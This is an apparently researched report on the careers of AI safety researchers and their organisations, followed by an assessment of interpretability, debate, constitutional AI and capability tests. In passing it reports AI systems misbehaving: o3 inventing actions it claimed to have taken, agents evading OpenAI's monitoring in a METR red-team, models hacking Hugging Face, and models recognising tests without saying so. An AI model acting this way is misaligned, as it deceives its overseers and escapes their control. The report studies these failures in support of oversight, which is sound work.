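Dragan is a roboticist whose Berkeley laboratory studies how robots can work with and around people. She counts by output because she was one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors in 2016 and 2017. Her reasons were unlike those of most recruits. In an undated statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan*, she said she was "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI soon. She thought existing methods gave designers no way to rule out harmful side effects, which could be catastrophic even with narrow systems. According to FAR AI's profile *Anca Dragan*,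 by July 2026 she was director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build general AI. She may have changed her mind about how soon it will arrive. She kept her post at Berkeley and in 2025 published a paper with Steinhardt on how attackers can combine several models that are each safe alone.

Grosse spent years studying how neural networks train and how to speed up their training, research that mainly advances AI capabilities. In the Future of Life Institute's *Roger Grosse*, a statement probably from 2021, he wrote that he intended to focus on safety as much as he could. He told the University of Toronto Magazine that he had more or less accepted the argument that very powerful AI would end badly, but had thought such AI was far away. Rapid progress in AI seems to have changed his priorities more than any recruiter did. In August 2026 his University of Toronto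 page described him as an associate professor who also works on Anthropic's alignment science team, where he traces models' behavior back to their training data.

Bowman finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2016, on early neural network models of text. He wrote on the Future of Life Institute's page *Samuel Bowman* that he expected companies to go on using machine learning in high-stakes settings even without proof that it was reliable. In the summer of 2022 he went on leave from New York University to lead a research group at Anthropic. His NYU page later said the leave would last "through at least 2025" and that he was taking no new students. He led an alignment group at the university until 2024 and was still on leave in September 2026, according to the Foresight Institute's page *Samuel Bowman*.

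| Professor | Took up safety | University post | Other post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | By 2016 | Associate professor, Berkeley (July 2026) | Chief executive, Transluce |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | By 2016 | Associate professor, MIT (July 2026) | None listed |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | By 2018 | Assistant professor, Princeton (May 2026) | Co-founder, Vault Robotics |
| David Krueger | By 2018 | Assistant professor, Montreal (2026) | Chief executive, Evitable |
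| Anca Dragan | By 2016 | Associate professor, Berkeley (July 2026) | Director of AI safety and alignment, Google DeepMind |
| Roger Grosse | About 2021 | Associate professor, Toronto (August 2026) | Alignment researcher, Anthropic |
| Sam Bowman | By 2022 | Associate professor on leave, NYU (September 2026) | Safety researcher, Anthropic |

Six of the seven have a second job, so "professor" poorly describes how most of them spend their time. Bowman, for example, has been at Anthropic for four years, but a survey of university staff pages would still count him as an academic.

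### Measuring a professor's influence

The simplest measure is the number of papers. ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* lists 80 publications, the most recent a 2026 ICLR paper on teaching language models to describe what is happening inside other models. The count measures Steinhardt's productivity but not whether anyone acted on his work.

Whether companies use a paper's results is more informative. Steinhardt co-wrote MMLU, the exam that DeepMind used to test Chinchilla. Few academic papers have been used more widely in industry. But the exam measures how much a model knows, so it gave companies a score to compete on and may have helped capabilities research more than safety. Credit is hard to assign here too. In the staff list of its appeal to donors, *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, Transluce credits Steinhardt with writing *Concrete Problems* and designing MMLU, but does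 not mention his five co-authors on the first or Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the second.

Professors reach the most people through their courses, but courses leave the least evidence of their effect. Russell's textbook, written with Peter Norvig, is used at more than 1,300 universities, according to CHAI. That figure doesn't measure how many readers became interested in safety, and most of them took the course to learn how to build AI systems.

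Students are probably a professor's largest contribution, but training them takes years. Hadfield-Menell started at MIT in July 2021, and a doctorate usually takes five or six years, so his first students are only now finishing. The Safe Robotics Lab announced one completed doctorate in August 2025 and another in April 2026. It is too early to follow what the cohort's own students go on to do, but it is possible to follow the people who studied alongside the cohort.

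### Where one Berkeley centre's students went

CHAI opened in August 2016 with a $5.6 million grant from Open Philanthropy, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. In September 2026 its alumni list included 15 former doctoral students.

| Destination | Former doctoral students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University faculty | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) | 3 (20%) |
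| Large AI companies | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) | 5 (33%) |
| Safety non-profits | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) | 5 (33%) |
| Elsewhere | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) | 2 (13%) |

At least nine of the 15 (60%) were working on safety: the five at non-profits, plus Hadfield-Menell, Fernández Fisac, Shah and Toyer, who is on OpenAI's model safety team. A broad definition would also count Milli, whose work includes designing goals for AI systems that lead to better results for society. Milli was also one of the 12 Open Philanthropy fellows whose outcomes were unknown. Counting Milli as a safety researcher raises safety's share of the 21 authors and fellows from 19% to 24%.

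All three professors had begun their doctorates by 2013, before the centre existed. Of the people with a listed start date, eight started in 2016 or later, and none of them took a faculty post. Three joined non-profits, four joined large AI companies and one joined Cruise, which was developing self-driving cars. The later students have had less time to become professors, but the shift away from faculty posts is still striking for a university research centre.

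CHAI does not keep every entry on its list up to date, and still gives Hadfield-Menell's rank as assistant professor. The list is also incomplete, since the centre chooses whom to include and has an obvious reason to include its successful alumni. Gleave's entry, at least, is easy to check, and he still ran FAR AI in August 2026, according to the Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*.

Gleave's career also shows how several organizations can claim the same success. Russell supervised him, Open Philanthropy gave him a fellowship, and he spent time at DeepMind with Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving. Anyone adding up the safety researchers each produced would count him three times.

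The centre did not turn all of these people towards safety either. Filan was already writing about it with Tom Everitt in 2016, and Shah was convinced before he joined. Toyer is more likely to have changed direction at Berkeley, since as an undergraduate he worked on automated planning, satellite data and recognizing human poses in video.

More recent students also seem to be going into companies. BAIR (2026), the university's wider AI laboratory, listed 37 new doctoral graduates. Six were going to companies that build large language models. Two had faculty posts, and one of those two would also work for Amazon. Russell had supervised two of the 37. Hanlin Zhu, who studied reasoning in language models, went to OpenAI, and Niklas Lauffer, who worked on safety, went to Google DeepMind.

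### Steinhardt's Transluce

Steinhardt found another way to work independently on the most advanced models. He and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT, launched Transluce in October 2024 to build public tools for examining AI systems. They argue that companies should not be the only judges of their own models, and that AI agents produce records too large for people to read. Transluce therefore trains AI models to search those records for odd behaviour and explain it.

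More than 25 organizations, including Anthropic and DeepMind, were using Transluce's main tool, Docent, when Transluce appealed for funds. Anthropic used it in safety tests before releasing Claude 4. Transluce also tested OpenAI's o3 before release and found that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for the user. In September 2026, according to Transluce's *Research*, it published an investigation of AI agents that had targeted American and Canadian government websites. This is a good record of getting results into use for a two-year-old laboratory, although most of the evidence comes from Transluce itself.

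Transluce depends on the industry for money more than its purpose would suggest. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were personal donations without conditions, and the companies gave nothing. Transluce also bars staff with a significant financial interest in a company from evaluating its models. Even so, it examines OpenAI after receiving almost a third of a year's revenue from employees of OpenAI's main rival.

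That examination began in December 2026. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff are spending six weeks inside OpenAI to assess the tests it uses to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can read the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay for the work. It also approves the staff, decides whether they may see more, and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report.

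Transluce is not allowed to publish results about unreleased models. It can say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full results. Transluce had been pressing for this kind of access. It chairs a forum of outside evaluators which, according to Transluce's *Governance*, published an open letter in September asking all the leading companies to let them in. Dario Amodei was calling for the same thing that month, so the letter was not the only pressure on OpenAI.

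### What a university post allows

Universities are good at training people, as CHAI's alumni show, and their staff can study subjects that would embarrass an AI company. In 2025, for example, Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues wrote about how companies' choices shape the abuse of deepfake videos. No company had to approve that paper, whereas OpenAI will see Transluce's report before the public does. Professors who also work for a company have less of this freedom. Grosse and Bowman may be as candid as anyone, but their opinions of Anthropic are not independent.

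The main argument against working at a university is the lack of computing power. Universities were already far behind OpenAI when it trained GPT-3. Recent evidence about what safety professors can afford is thin, but Transluce gives some idea of the gap. It wanted to increase its computing budget tenfold, and was trying to raise $11 million in a year for all its work. Anthropic has committed to spending more than 6,000 times that amount on computing alone over 12 months. Some questions also require access that can't be bought. Grosse's research on training data, for example, is much easier inside a company that has both the model and the data.

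The loss of students to companies is a weaker objection than it looks, because Shah and Toyer went on doing safety research in industry. At DeepMind, Shah helped to lead a team larger than most university groups. Universities do lose future teachers, which matters if each professor can train a dozen researchers. The loss is greater when graduates move into capabilities research, but a list of employers doesn't show how many did. Transluce told donors that it regularly competes with the top companies for staff and wins, so researchers don't always take the job with the higher pay.

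Krueger has made the most unusual use of academic freedom. In 2023 he helped found the British government's AI safety institute and proposed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI that the Center for AI Safety published. In 2025 he founded Evitable to inform the public about large-scale dangers from AI and organize people to confront them. On his profile at Manifund, a charitable funding site, he lists his job at Evitable before his professorship.

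Mila treats outreach and advocacy as part of Krueger's work, so he can campaign and keep his post, while Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before making public accusations against it. The campaign takes time from Krueger's research and students, and people who dislike its aims may trust his technical findings less. He evidently thinks a shortage of papers is no longer the main problem.

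## New research organizations, evaluators and government posts

Members of the cohort started several organizations outside the AI companies, including Krueger's campaign group. Most of the others do research or test AI systems, and they all date from 2021 or later, after the founders of Anthropic had left OpenAI. Two members, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, also took senior government posts, and both now run their own research groups.

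### Six organizations

| Organization | Started | Main founder | Founder took up safety | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | 2021 | Paul Christiano | Before 2015 | Five full-time researchers, including Christiano (September) |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Buck Shlegeris | By 2019 | Helped to test OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents |
| METR | 2022, as part of ARC | Beth Barnes | By 2019 | At least 33 staff (November) |
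| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Dan Hendrycks | By 2018 | Hendrycks is executive director (June) |
| FAR AI | 2022 | Adam Gleave | By 2018 | Gleave runs it (August) |
| Resolution | 2026 | Geoffrey Irving | 2017 | Hiring; aims for 40–80 staff by 2028 |

Christiano was interested in AI safety before 2015, but he counts because he joined OpenAI in 2017 to work on it. Shlegeris was a software engineer who entered the field through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the recruitment of machine learning researchers had little to do with his path. Several co-founders apparently took up safety only after 2019 and so fall outside the cohort: Nate Thomas and Bill Zito at Redwood, Oliver Zhang at the Center for AI Safety, Karl Berzins at FAR AI, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who gave up a tenured post before helping to found Resolution.

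METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, inside Christiano's organization, according to METR's page about him. Barnes had earlier worked at OpenAI on debates between AI systems. METR studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on course to lose control of them. For most of its history it measured what agents could do. More recently it has also studied whether they might do things nobody intended and whether anyone would notice.

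Redwood studies the related problem of safely getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to do harm. FAR AI does technical safety research and runs events for the field.

The Center for AI Safety has moved closest to politics. In June 2026 it opened an institute in Washington to advise the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress on advanced AI, according to its announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). A former naval officer who advised the defence secretary on China runs the institute, and its chief operating officer is a former acting secretary of commerce. The center's new president, Devin Kim, leads its research and strategy. He came from Elon Musk's company xAI, where he led work on the tools used to train its Grok models after their initial training.

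### Paul Christiano

Christiano joined OpenAI after a doctorate in learning theory. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, he had left to run ARC. He was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, and a board member of Ought, another research non-profit.

In 2023 Anthropic's board chose Paul Christiano as one of the first five members of the trust that now elects most of the company's directors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. He left the trust in April 2024 to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to a company statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) describes the job as designing and running tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities that matter to national security. The government later renamed the institute the Center for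 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Christiano served as its technical lead.

By July 2026 Christiano was running ARC again and working for the government one day a week. He explains in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If that happens, he thinks researchers will probably have months or years to find alternatives amid a great deal of chaos, so he wants some of them to start now.

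ARC hopes to explain what a neural network does by analysing its internal calculations. At present, the way to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem is to run it and count. ARC wants to work out the rate from the network itself. Researchers could also use such an explanation to predict when a model would start to behave differently, for instance if it told the truth only because its calculations indicated that it was still in training. Developers could then take that prediction into account when training the model.

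The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. In the discussion that followed, he also gave one of the main arguments against his own project, which is that existing methods may be good enough in principle, but AI may still take over because companies apply them badly. In that case, the lack of a new theory would not have been the problem.

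Christiano had planned to spend the following six months mainly on ARC. But on 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that he was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had also joined the company's board, but he is only a non-voting observer there. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, has a similar arrangement. Kolter may attend all the company's board meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions, according to Fortune (2025).

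In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed that OpenAI could greatly reduce the danger if it "rises to the occasion". He added that his joining was not an endorsement, and that the world should judge AI companies by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

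In the same statement he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the next year at 4%. Ten weeks later he told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) reported this under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The change may be smaller than it looks, because 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% when compared by ratio. But he had become more worried, and he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

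He also told Patel that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. Otherwise, he argued, a company that slowed down for safety might find that a foreign rival had stolen its methods and was advancing quickly. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently broken into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, far enough to extract most of their work on algorithms. Fixing this would take months, he said, perhaps up to 12. He conceded that few people share his view.

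### Geoffrey Irving

Irving began in computational physics and geometry and earned screen credits on *WALL•E* and *Up* for his work for film studios, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. He then helped lead a Google Brain project on proving theorems with neural networks. After working at OpenAI and DeepMind, he left the industry in December 2023 for Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. He started there in April 2024 as a research director and later became chief scientist.

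In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for the move. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also thought technical work close to policy had an even greater shortage of senior people than companies' safety teams did. Of the many people he consulted, all but one told him to go.

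Irving had a further reason, which bears on whether recruitment into safety worked. He wrote that safety research inside AI companies makes AI safer but also speeds it up. He thought the benefits outweighed the harm in many cases, but he found the trade-off uncomfortable and was relieved to do work he was confident was good overall. His unease is informed, because he had helped design Gopher and had brought the case for scaling from OpenAI to DeepMind, but he did not estimate the size of either effect.

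Within days of his arrival, officials asked him to check the technical details in the commitments AI companies were about to make in Seoul. At first he spent about 80% of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, he spent about 80% of it advising research teams across the institute.

Irving left the institute in 2026 to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls the job his favourite so far. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies because they had the models and the computers. He now thinks this is true only of some projects, such as those that need reinforcement learning at full scale. He argues that people inside the companies come to see those projects as the important ones, partly through groupthink,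 and so neglect other strategies.

In June 2026 Irving and colleagues from the institute joined researchers from the alignment theory group Timaeus to launch a non-profit called Sequent. Jack Clark of Anthropic reported the launch in his newsletter on 15 June (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). About two weeks after the launch, Irving announced that the non-profit would change its name to Resolution because a friend had just started a company called Sequent.

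Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants reasons to expect that it will be safe. One approach is to prove that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably unlikely, given enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, so Resolution plans to prove results under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It also studies debate, a method that Irving proposed in 2018. Debate may have a safe outcome in theory that practical training never reaches. To find out, Resolution wants to combine debate with a theory of how networks learn. Its founders say that all their approaches could fail.

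They considered joining an AI company but decided against it. They wrote that if they find only evidence that alignment is very hard, "it is easier to be loud from the outside". They also think the companies' safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, and that urgent work would pull them into the same ones.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million of firm support and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant process took only six weeks. The total is about 45 times what the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, set aside for all 15 doctoral fellows of 2018 and 2019.

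### What outside evaluators can do

Outsiders can publish findings that a company would prefer to keep quiet. In October 2026 METR released *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which describes an attempt to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood, had three weeks of deep access and found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the red-teaming began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its strongest models.

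OpenAI's own safety staff could have found the same gaps, and perhaps some had. But they could not have told the public without the company's permission, and if they had reported finding no problems, readers would have had good reason to doubt them. METR also carried out a similar test at Anthropic. No employee of either company could have run both tests, so only an outsider can compare the two.

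Outside groups can also prepare for dangers that companies have not yet acted on. When Britain's institute began research on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, no developer had defences against them, so its researchers split into two teams, one to simulate the defences and one to attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors to help control such agents. Irving does not claim that the institute's research caused this, and the companies had their own reasons, but the research was available when they needed it.

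Governments also have the advantage that their scientists can take results directly to ministers. Irving says the institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model attracted wide attention inside the British government and among its partners. Much of the rest of this influence is confidential, and his account is almost the only evidence for it.

### How independent they are

The most obvious limit is access, which the companies control. METR objected when people described its tests of early versions of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement, did not have enough access for a proper evaluation, and was not allowed to share its findings outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that the results would affect whether the models were released.

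The three weeks at OpenAI show how much has changed since then, but a company can still control what the public learns. When METR assessed how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers, which may well be true. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of what it saw, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

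METR accepts no payment from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations. According to an earlier appeal by Barnes, it used to accept donations from the companies' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funds. It now refuses all donations from employees of the leading companies. This is stricter than Transluce's policy and costs METR potential donations, because many Anthropic employees became rich when the company listed its shares. METR still accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies for its tests and its own research, which a company could withdraw if it disliked METR's findings.

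Resolution depends heavily on the judgement of Coefficient Giving, its only funder for now. It hopes to raise more money later, and expects the OpenAI Foundation and people made rich by Anthropic's listing to become important donors to AI safety. Its founders may find it harder to speak out about OpenAI and Anthropic if they come to rely on that money.

Recruitment is a constraint too. Barnes argues that METR can judge companies' safety claims only if it employs people who could otherwise work at those companies, and it has to compete with the salaries the companies offer. It has had some success, and by November 2026 its staff list included Josh Engels, who had resigned from DeepMind's safety team two months earlier, and Ryan Greenblatt, previously Redwood's chief scientist. But when one outside group hires from another, the total number of outside experts stays the same. Resolution's founders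 admit that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and they took several people from the British government's alignment team as well as its chief scientist.

The outside groups also have close personal ties. METR grew out of ARC, and Shlegeris of Redwood sits on ARC's three-person board with Christiano and Ben Hoskin, according to ARC. METR and Redwood later tested OpenAI together. These groups are more independent of the companies than of one another, so if they share a mistaken assumption about how AI systems go wrong, a second opinion from another of them may not reveal it.

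Christiano once shared a home with Dario Amodei, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. He has since helped to oversee Anthropic, tested AI models for the government and joined the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. People keep offering him these posts because he knows more about the subject than almost anyone who could replace him. METR investigated an incident in August 2026 in which OpenAI's models had hacked the company Hugging Face, and Christiano, a former METR board member, joined OpenAI's board a month later. METR now states on its website that he has no connection with it.

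### Christiano's terms of recusal

Christiano's most direct conflict of interest is that he helps govern OpenAI while advising CAISI, a government body that tests OpenAI's models. According to a footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI but takes no part there in anything related to OpenAI or in evaluating any company's models.

The ban on all evaluations may be broader than necessary, but the extra breadth is sensible. If he withdrew only from OpenAI's cases, he could still help test a new model from Anthropic or Google, learn its weaknesses and recommend restrictions on it, all of which could benefit OpenAI.

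Recusal also deprives the government of his help with the work it hired him to do in 2024, and it leaves some conflicts unresolved. He can apparently still advise on general standards that OpenAI would have to meet along with everyone else. The footnote contains no rule for the opposite case, in which OpenAI's board discusses a government test. He also still knows what he learned about rival companies' models while testing them, though confidentiality rules presumably forbid him to use it.

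In 2024 he dealt with a similar conflict by resigning from Anthropic's trust before he began testing AI models for the government. Outsiders can check a resignation more easily than a recusal, because they can see whether a person holds a post but not whether he stayed out of a meeting. Resigning this time would have meant giving up either CAISI or OpenAI, and he evidently thought he could do some good at both.

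Financial News reported suspicions that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation, and listed other recent moves, including Matt Clifford's from the chair of a British government research agency to Anthropic. Christiano's public statements don't fit that pattern well. Two months after his appointment, he was calling for OpenAI to suspend some of its most valuable research, which a company would be unlikely to want from a lobbyist. However, he was speaking as a private citizen and declined to say where anyone at the companies stood. The public doesn't know whether he has persuaded OpenAI's safety committee to ask for the suspension.

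## Judging the safety research they produced

Companies and governments keep giving members of the cohort senior posts, so they evidently value what these people know. That doesn't show that the cohort's research has made AI safer. Three tests help to decide whether it has:

- The research solves a real failure of AI systems, or at least measures one.
- Companies that build advanced AI use it.
- Ordinary product work would not have produced it.

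RLHF shows why the last test is necessary. Customers wanted obedient models too, so a company with no interest in safety would have had good reason to develop RLHF. The table applies the tests to the cohort's other main lines of research.

| Line of research | Members of the cohort involved | Real failure | Developers use it | Beyond product work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Chris Olah | Measures some | Yes, in audits | Yes |
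| Debate | Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei | In experiments | Mainly as research | Yes |
| Constitutional AI | Amodei, Tom Brown, Olah | Reduces harmful answers | Yes | Partly |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Beth Barnes, Christiano, Irving | Measures several | Yes | Mostly |
| Safety policies | Amodei, Rohin Shah | Indirectly | Yes, but they revise them | Yes |

### Interpretability, from circuits to features and back to neurons

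Olah wants to explain what a neural network does by examining its parts. The obvious part to start with is the neuron, a unit that combines many numbers into one. In 2019 he and Nick Cammarata were looking for circuits in InceptionV1, a network that recognizes images. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that carries out one step of the network's computation. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

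The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, researchers have to separate these concepts before they can study the network. They usually do this with a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activity of the first using a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. According to Anthropic (2025), Olah's team first identified the features and then traced the circuits that connected them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words.

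Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the untangling was mostly unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he blamed the confusing neurons on faults in InceptionV1's design and on weak tools. With ordinary design improvements and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. The one circuit that he and Olah had presented as superposition seemed to store a feature for cars among neurons for dogs, but no later part of the network retrieves that feature. He also estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately.

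Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on a model with 35 billion parameters, which uses only some groups of its neurons for each token. In the groups in use, they kept the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons and switched off the other 92%. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to predict which passages would make a neuron respond. It picked the right passage over random text 95% of the time. Predicting new behaviour is much better evidence than a description that merely sounds right, although telling a relevant passage from a random one is fairly easy.

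A small share of a large model's neurons can still be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron had a single clear function, no person could follow an explanation with 286,000 parts, so AI would have to do most of the reading.

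Other researchers' results are closer to Cammarata's. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. If these results are right, much of the field spent years working around a problem that Olah had partly misread. The detour produced useful tools, but it is a good reason not to measure progress in interpretability by the number of papers.

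Those tools are now used for more modest jobs. Anthropic trained a system to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The translations showed that the model sometimes recognized a test without mentioning it, and AI auditors that used them were better at finding why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research. Single neurons have been less impressive in practice. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

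DeepMind and Anthropic have both changed their plans accordingly. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) announced that DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering networks to problems it could solve more directly. Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai co-wrote the paper and resigned from DeepMind nine months later. A year after that announcement, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have already misbehaved and researchers need to find out why.

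Little of this would have come from product work, because a company can sell a model without knowing how it works. But commercial interest is growing. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

### Debate and the supervision of stronger systems

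Debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge, is meant to let people evaluate the work of a system that knows more than they do. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving traced the idea to complexity theory, where researchers study how someone with little computing power can check the work of someone with much more. The method works if a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

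Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested a toy version of debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their judge was a simple program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six of the image's pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two systems that could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%.

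*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) had language models debate questions about long texts that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one.

In both experiments the judges lacked information, but a person supervising a superhuman system might have all the information and still not understand it. A DeepMind group that included Shah studied this problem in 2024 by having weak models judge stronger ones. Debate helped when the judge could not see the relevant text. On tasks without this limitation, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

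Debate is therefore still a research project, and Irving is continuing it at Resolution. In practice, developers use a much simpler kind of supervision. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that they typically have one AI agent review the actions and written reasoning of another. This saves human time but doesn't solve the problem of checking work that neither the person nor the monitor understands.

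### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI replaces many of the human judgements in RLHF with written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, including Amodei, Brown and Olah, introduced it in *Constitutional AI* (2022). First, the model answers a request likely to provoke a harmful reply, criticizes its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, the model writes pairs of answers, and an AI system picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, as in RLHF. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but not for harm.

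The experiment used 16 principles and about 183,000 provocative requests, more than three-quarters of them written by a model. Contractors conversed with the resulting models and made about 8,000 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,000 for helpfulness. They found the constitutional models less harmful than models trained with ordinary RLHF, and about as helpful. The constitutional models also tended to explain their objections where the older ones gave evasive replies. Part of the advantage may come from the contractors' instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

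Anthropic still trains Claude on a written constitution, which has grown well beyond rules about harmful requests. It also applies the idea to separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes a newer version that combines filters with probes, which detect problems by reading a model's internal activity and need little computation. The combination made fewer errors and used much less computation. The same digest reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI during training cut misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9% in one experiment, so written examples of good conduct seem to affect behaviour they don't directly cover.

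The method clearly reduces a real failure, and a developer uses it. Product work might have produced it anyway, since any company would like cheaper training data and a less evasive chatbot. Commercial motives do less to explain why the constitution was published. Outsiders can compare Claude's behaviour with it and complain when the two differ, which they could not do with thousands of private judgements by contractors.

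### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Customers want to know what a model can do for them, and rarely ask whether it could help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control. Safety researchers therefore had to develop many of the tests for these dangers themselves. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, the group Barnes founded, timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They used these times to estimate the length of task that each AI model would complete successfully half the time. For the best model they tested, this was about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The result gives governments some warning that models are becoming more autonomous, though a company can also advertise a high score.

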